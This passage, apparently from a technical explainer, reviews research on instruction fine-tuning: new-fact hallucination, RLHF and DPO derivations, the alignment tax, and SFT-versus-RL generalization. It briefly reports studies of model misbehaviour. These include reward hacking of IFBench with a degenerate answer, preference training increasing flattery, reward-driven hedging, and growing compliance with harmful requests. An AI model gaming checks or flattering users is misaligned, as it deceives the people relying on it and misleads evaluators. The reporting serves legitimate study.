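The definition also explains why the continuing gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found don't contradict the other evidence. A program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for a good score, but the best possible score may take a much longer one. One smaller base model, SmolLM3, reached its highest mathematics score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. On this account, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the final-layer test. They see no reason to limit superficial changes to that layer, and retraining it alone gave neither short programs nor high scores.

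The new definition sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and nobody can measure how long the program would have to be without a model. One result also fits less well. The team's best mathematics score from SmolLM3's base version was 58.4%, but the post-trained version reached 82.8%. The search may have missed a better program, or post-training may have added something that the base model lacked. The post-training data included training problems from the same mathematics collection, and post-training involved more than instruction fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this result how much instruction fine-tuning contributed.

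### When the answers contain facts the model lacks

If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model has already learned, it should be a poor way to teach new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They asked it each factual question with ten different sets of solved examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

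The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With 50 passes, it learned them all and became worse at answering questions about other facts. After training only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had previously known very well was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation described the pattern well:

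accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning to answer with a known one did good.

Removing unknown facts from the training data prevented most of the damage. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" also worked, but the model then gave fewer correct answers. When the data had equal numbers of known and unknown facts and training was stopped early, the model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all questions. It got about 22% of all questions wrong, compared with 57% for the other model.

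Gekhman and colleagues think the slow learning of new facts supports the idea that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. But the choice of training examples also affected how well the model could use its existing knowledge, even though the answers all had the same simple format. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right led to 69.9% accuracy on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right.

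Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with multiple-choice questions in *Learning or Self-aligning?*. Using instruction fine-tuning to teach a model world knowledge often did not help and sometimes did clear harm. The training worked better when it kept the model's existing knowledge consistent.

Newer models also become less accurate on known facts when fine-tuned on unknown ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

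Ordinary instruction data did less damage. The same model's accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% before fine-tuning to 79.5% after training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, after first rising. This is a more realistic test than training on thousands of obscure facts, and it suggests that the loss from a typical instruction set may be modest. The loss could still matter to developers who train a small model on a stronger model's answers, since those answers may contain many facts the small model has never learned.

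### What changes inside the network?

One explanation for the errors is that a model trained on facts it doesn't know can't recall the answers, so it learns to make up something plausible whenever it gets a question. Another is that the network runs out of room and new facts push out old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by teaching the model which countries invented places were in. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

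The facts were equally new in both cases, and the model learned all of them. With a million invented facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but the codes never reduced it by more than 4. Neither explanation predicts such a difference. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy was steadily larger the more the base model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities.

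This points to interference between similar names. In the team's simplified account, each name has an internal vector, and learning a fact about a new name changes the model's answer for an old one in proportion to

k_new · k_old,

the overlap between their vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece, while a random code has little overlap with Milan. The measurements inside the network fit this account. The internal representations of known places drifted by about 5% as the model learned to answer questions in the required format, whichever names it trained on. With realistic names, the drift continued to about 11%.

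The experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches models to make up more answers to questions they never could answer. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

Limiting which weights the training changed prevented most of the interference. A language model's layers contain attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward parts, which process each position separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention weights taught the model to answer in the right format and left it 93.1% accurate on known facts, but it learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward weights did as much damage as training everything. In this setting, learning a format and learning facts depend on partly different weights. Penalising the model for moving too far from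 its earlier predictions also helped, letting it learn the new facts with a loss of only about 2 points.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them before fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data for one attribute, such as field of study, covered only unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. Even a few unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy a lot if the training data had no familiar ones of the same type.

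The errors coincided with the model paying less attention to the person's name and more to the surrounding words of the question as it began its answer. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored attention to names and prevented many of the errors.

This could still be consistent with the finding that training the attention weights alone is almost harmless. How much attention a name receives depends on its internal representation as well as on those weights, so changes in the feed-forward parts could also disturb it. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Both studied mainly short factual questions, so their results explain how fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge better than how a model comes to treat text as a request.

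## How does it differ from training on human preferences?

Instruction fine-tuning shows a model one good answer to each request. Preference training uses comparisons, in which a person, or sometimes another model, reads several answers to the same request and judges which is better. These comparisons mark some answers as worse, which instruction fine-tuning doesn't do. But they don't show what an ideal answer would look like, and the preferred answer may only be the best of several poor ones.

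Comparisons are also easier to collect, because people find it much easier to pick the best response from a group than to write a good one (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*).

### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI used both kinds of data to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The company hired about 40 contractors as labelers, and most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

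The labelers first wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers with supervised learning, going through the data 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting the labelers' exact words, as measured by the loss on answers outside the training set, but people's ratings of the model's own answers continued to rise.

For the second step, the team collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, most of them written by the supervised models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single score. The loss for one ranking is

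L = −[2 / K(K − 1)] Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the labeler preferred in a pair, y⁻ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and the sum covers every pair in the ranking. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The scores have no natural zero because only the differences between them matter.

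The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The model wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the supervised model it started from, and E is the average over answers y that p itself writes. KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as p moves away from p₀. The number β sets how much that movement costs. This whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

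Training on human preferences takes more computation than supervised fine-tuning. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times as much as the supervised step.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the objective above has an exact solution,

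p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. In practice, Z(x) is too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[p*(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

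L = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x)]).

The symbols mean the same as before. This loss is calculated entirely from the two models' probabilities, so developers can minimise it in much the same way as the supervised loss. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could break down. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

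The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. A supervised loss on y⁺ rises whenever y⁺ becomes less likely.

### One example, two methods

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, a curt one and a full one. At the start, it gives the curt answer 80% of the time and the full one 20% of the time. The reward is 0 for the curt answer and 1 for the full one, and β is 0.5. The exact solution multiplies the curt answer's probability by e⁰ = 1 and the full answer's by e² ≈ 7.39:

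- curt: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- full: 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48

The total is 2.28, so the best model gives the full answer 1.48/2.28 ≈ 65% of the time. The table shows why this share isn't higher.

| Share of full answers | Average reward | KL from the start | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

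Always giving the full answer earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels the whole gain. The best share of full answers would be over 99.9% with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1) and only 29% with a stronger one (β = 2).

DPO also gives the full answer a probability of 65%. With a reward difference of 1, labelers prefer the full answer in 73% of comparisons. At 65%, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss is 0.5 × (log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)) ≈ 1, which also gives 73%, so the model's implied preferences match the labelers'. If the labelers had chosen the full answer every time, the loss would have kept falling as the probability of the curt answer approached zero.

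Supervised training can get there too. If 65% of the answers in the training data are full, and q is the model's probability of giving a full answer, the average loss is

L = −[0.65 log q + 0.35 log(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.65.

This equivalence holds beyond the example. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to approximating a fixed target distribution. *SuperHF* (2023) uses the same formula for the target, p*, and derives the RLHF loss as a divergence from it, KL(p ‖ p*). Supervised training on samples from p* would minimise the reverse divergence, KL(p* ‖ p). Both divergences are zero when p equals p*, so a model that can match the target exactly ends up with the same distribution either way.

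In practice, supervised training needs people to write the full answers, and the 65% has to be present in the data. In preference training, nobody chooses that figure, because it follows from the starting model, the reward and β.

The starting model also matters more in preference training. If it gave the full answer only 0.1% of the time, the same reward and β would raise this to 0.7%. If it never gave the full answer, no reward could change that, because zero times any factor is still zero. The target of supervised training on the same data would still be 65%.

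The two methods can also be combined. In rejection sampling, which Patel presents as a step between them, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a person or another model picks the best, and supervised training continues on the chosen answers. If the example model, which gives full answers 20% of the time, writes four answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is full is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A judge who picks a full answer whenever there is one would therefore produce a training set with about 59% full answers. Training still uses the supervised loss, but the model writes the answers itself and comparisons determine which ones it trains on.

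### Copied mistakes

A supervised model imitates its training answers whether or not they are good. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should be able to identify it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a programming assistant should detect common mistakes without making them as often as ordinary programmers do.

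In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how training on poor answers can affect a model by fine-tuning the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions of different quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and programming, and the percentage of requirements met on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

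| Training answers | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Low-quality solutions (NuminaMath) | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Checked solutions, reasoning removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

After training on the low-quality solutions, the model did worse on everything in the table, including the mathematics it was trained on. Preference comparisons could have marked these solutions as bad, but a supervised loss treats every target as correct.

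### Chasing the reward

Preference training can go wrong because the reward model only estimates what people want. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, 72.6%, but this still leaves many errors. Because reinforcement learning favours answers with high scores, it also favours answers that the reward model rates too highly, a problem called over-optimisation.

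Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's habit of hedging came from its reward model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors and outcomes. The labelers were told to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the team thinks the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

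The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on and preserves some variety. Korbak and Perez show that without it, maximising the reward makes the model's output collapse, just as the example model would give the full answer every time. The penalty needs careful tuning, though. Labelers gave InstructGPT's answers low ratings when the penalty's weight, β, was 0 or 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

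### The alignment tax

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they published scores for each type of training. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompts included solved examples. SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and translation are scored by overlap with reference answers. The other rows show percentages.

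| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

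Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the drop in reading comprehension and translation, but supervised training alone also lowered scores. Translation and HellaSwag each fell by about 5 points, and DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no solved examples. Part of the DROP decline may come from the format of the answers. A reference answer can be as short as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences would score lower even when it gives the same information.

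The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, where supervised training barely changed the score and reinforcement learning tripled it. Supervised training on Alpaca nearly doubled a smaller Llama model's score on the same test, so the size of the gain probably depends on the answers in the training data.

The reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model than the one in the table, so the columns are also not quite successive stages of one model. That starting model was trained on the labelers' answers for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

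The last column shows the team's remedy. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on ordinary pretraining text, which added a term to the objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀) + γ E[log p(z)],

where z is a piece of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of this term. This recovered most of the losses without making labelers like the answers noticeably less. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β a hundred times the default failed to restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. The penalty applies only to customers' prompts, which may be why it protected other abilities less well than a wide range of ordinary text.

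### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In 2025, researchers began to debate whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces narrower skills than reinforcement learning (RL). Most of their experiments use tasks with answers that a program can check, so the rewards are based on correctness rather than human preferences. The debate is still relevant here because it concerns a general weakness in learning from demonstrations.

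*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to use four cards in a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Both methods started from the same version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already had some supervised training, and used the same amount of computation.

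| Test with a changed rule | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The card game figures are games solved. The navigation figures are correct steps.)

Supervised training made the model worse under the new rule every time. Reinforcement learning helped in the card game, but only slightly, and the model still failed about 85% of the games.

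These results seem to conflict with FLAN, which learned from demonstrations and improved on types of task outside its training data. But FLAN trained on dozens of datasets with ten templates each, while the models in this experiment trained on one task under one rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the unchanging prompt caused the poor generalization. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and then had to use other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

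The team also ran a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. A model trained on a fixed prompt succeeded 93% of the time in this test, but never when the scoring matched the prompt. It could still solve the puzzles, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. The table gives success rates for a Qwen model.

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbers instead of words | Larger grid, two boxes | Trick version |
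|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, fixed prompt, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, varied prompts, worked reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Giving the actions random names in each training example helped the model handle the changed instructions, but not harder puzzles. For those, it also needed training answers that showed the reasoning. With both changes, supervised training beat reinforcement learning in nearly every test. The main exception was the card game with five cards, where a Llama model reached 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with supervised training.

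The reinforcement learning in this comparison may have been weak, since it left the Llama model at only 43% on the original Sokoban puzzle. The supervised models also learned from the results of reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained that way on each task.

Too little training may explain other failures. When Ren and colleagues trained a model for one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning, as in an earlier comparison, it improved at mathematics but got worse on IFEval. With eight passes, scores in other areas dipped and then usually rose above those of the base model. Repetition helped even when the number of training steps stayed the same. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500 examples and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000.

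Even training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the same model's score on those science questions from 44.1% to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues think that stronger models learn general habits from these solutions, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, while weaker models mostly copy their length. But the models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational. All of these models had only supervised training, so the study shows that such training can generalise, but not whether it does so as well as reinforcement learning.

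*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on equal amounts of data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, whereas a typical supervised set has one. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one correct answer per problem scored lower than that. Supervised training scored nearly as high when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. Adding 98,000 incorrect answers matched reinforcement learning, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps. The best mixture, with 90% of answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, scored higher than reinforcement learning.

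Formatting probably caused some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the base model scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score much higher than 1.1%, so the fine-tuned model must usually have failed to give its choice in a form the scoring program could read.

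The supervised loss therefore doesn't prevent a model from generalising. With varied prompts, good solutions and enough training, supervised training can match reinforcement learning on these tasks. But in the two studies where it did, many or most of the training answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised training was effective at passing on good answers but depended on another method to find them.

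Others have tried to fix the problem by changing the loss or the training data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. If that probability is p, training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of p(1 − p) instead of the usual 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the strength falls from 0.98 to about 0.02, while for one at 0.9 it hardly changes. The method did better than ordinary supervised training on several difficult tests, including mathematics and programming. It should also make a model slow to learn anything it gives a low probability, though teaching such things is sometimes the purpose of the training. For models that process images as well as text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples instead.

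### Whose answers the model trains on

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and makes bad answers less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated these two differences in *RL's Razor*, a study of how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Among models equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained with supervision.

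For the chemistry questions, the team compared four methods.

| Answers used in training | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, newly written | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| A fixed set from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO. 1–0 Reinforce has the model write answers and then applies the supervised loss to the correct ones, much like rejection sampling repeated at every step. The model forgot about as little with 1–0 Reinforce as with GRPO, so the protection came from training on its own answers rather than from the bad answers.

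Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. A model's own answers already have fairly high probability under that model, so training on them changes it less than training on someone else's text. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and 71% in the language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the higher figure. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

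InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern well. Its reinforcement learning also used the model's own answers, yet it lowered reading-comprehension and translation scores more than supervised training did, and a much larger KL penalty didn't restore them. A learned reward for open-ended answers may move a model further from its original behavior than a check for correct results does. The models also differed greatly in size and starting point, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

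DPO falls between the categories because developers usually have the supervised model write the answers for the comparisons. Those answers start out close to what the model would write, but they stay fixed as the model changes. The SimPO test used answers from other sources, so it doesn't show how much a model forgets when DPO uses answers the model wrote itself.

### The order of the stages

Developers usually put supervised training first because the later stages can strengthen only what a model already does. Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the base version of their Llama model in the card game, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies, and the program could not extract an answer to reward. Lin and colleagues, who had a similar problem, gave their models ten steps of supervised training first. This matches the worked example, where a reward hardly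 helped an answer that began at 0.1%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero successfully without a supervised stage, so the need for one depends on the base model.

Too much supervised training can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. When Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a heavily tuned model, it kept applying the old card values, and the training could not restore its performance under the new ones. The supervised stage has to make good answers common enough to be rewarded without making all other answers too rare to be sampled.

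Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, often using DPO instead of a reward model and PPO. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers comes last. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained in this order. Most of its improvement on IFEval came from supervised training. Preference training didn't improve that score further, but it made the model's answers shorter and less varied.

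Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat these stages by collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model on them, and running the reinforcement learning again. This keeps the reward model trained on the kind of answers it has to score. However, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from its supervised models.

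## Does it make a model more helpful?

Instruction fine-tuning usually makes a model more helpful, but the size of the improvement depends on the training data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and tested it on requests from its own customers. People rated this model above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 given a good prompt, and below a version trained on human-written answers to such requests.

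### How researchers measure helpfulness

Ouyang and colleagues consider an answer helpful if it does what the user wanted, even if the user worded the request badly or only hinted at the task with examples. Their labelers ranked answers from different models, rated each one from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it met a length limit.

The labelers had not written the requests, so they sometimes had to guess what the user meant. A rating from 1 to 7 can show that even the preferred answer is poor, but not what is wrong with it. Neither preferences nor ratings measure helpfulness alone, because in the final tests the labelers had instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. (When they produced the training data, helpfulness came first.)

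People can also prefer answers for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, such as length. In *PRISM-X*, preference training also increased flattery and attempts to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded both in short conversations, but these behaviors could harm them over time.

Many researchers use a strong model to judge answers because it costs less than hiring people. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. They doubt that GPT-4 was simply counting tokens, but a model could evidently score well by writing long and varied answers.

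Programs can check explicit requirements without a judge. IFEval and the newer IFBench both work this way. IFBench has 300 prompts and uses types of requirement that IFEval lacks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench after finding that most models had overfitted to a small set of requirements. It acknowledges that programs can't check many of the requirements real users set.

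Neither test scores the main task, as *LIFT* (2026) points out. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three model judges gave the model's answer to a request for an explanation an average score of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this 2 out of 10, but IFBench counts it as a full success.

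Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the check leaves out. If x is the request, c the added requirement and y the answer, then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The program checks only whether the answer meets the requirement, which is the first factor on the right. The second factor is how well the answer fits the request.

### FLAN's data on real requests

To compare training data fairly, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and a similar number from T0's much larger collection. They then picked the version of each model that their reward model scored highest, to give both a good chance of pleasing the labelers. The FLAN model's reward scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that longer training would not have helped much.

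On the 1-to-7 scale, both models scored above plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. That prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. So for these requests, fine-tuning on about 900,000 FLAN examples raised scores about as much as a well-chosen prompt did.

The model trained on labelers' demonstrations did better. The table shows how often labelers preferred other models' answers to its answers.

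| Model | Preferred to the demonstration-trained model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% |

The FLAN and T0 models did clearly worse than the demonstration-trained one, with win rates below 30% against it, though the paper calls them only "slightly worse". Labelers also preferred InstructGPT, which had preference training as well, to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

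Ouyang and colleagues explain this by the kinds of task in the datasets. Researchers tend to build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but customers mostly wanted help with other tasks. The amount of data can't explain the result, because the demonstration-trained model learned from only about 13,000 prompts.

| Type of request | Share |
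|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of these requests, while classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18%. A typical request was for a short story about a bear at the beach, or five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. The team's other explanation is that the inputs in public datasets are less varied than those real users provide.

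The test favoured InstructGPT because the prompts came from customers using earlier versions of it, and most of the judges had also produced its training data. The demonstration-trained model had the same advantages over FLAN and T0. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with judges who had produced none of the training data, although those judges came from the same suppliers.

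OpenAI's customers were not typical of everyone who might use a language model. They came from a waiting list that started with the company's own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. The results show that FLAN's data was a poor match for what these customers wanted. FLAN's data could still be the better choice for a business that needs to sort reviews or extract dates. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the most broadly capable model would train on both kinds of data.

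A better prompt for GPT-3 narrowed even the best InstructGPT model's lead. Labelers preferred that model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the contest-winning prompt. Still, they also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, so for these requests the effect of training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size.

### Choosing data for tests or for conversation

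Wang and colleagues compared twelve instruction datasets by fine-tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each, with supervised training only. They also tried a mixture of four datasets written by people, including FLAN, and a larger mixture that added three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models. They named the models trained on the larger mixture Tulu.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and school mathematics, and the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to Davinci-003's. The last column compares the average length of the training answers with FLAN's.

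| Training data | MMLU | School mathematics | AlpacaEval | Answer length (FLAN = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | – | – |
| FLAN (2022 version) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Worked reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 | 5.2 |
| Open Assistant, written by volunteers | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 | 6.8 |
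| ShareGPT, conversations shared by users | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 35.0 | – |
| Tulu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 56.5 | – |

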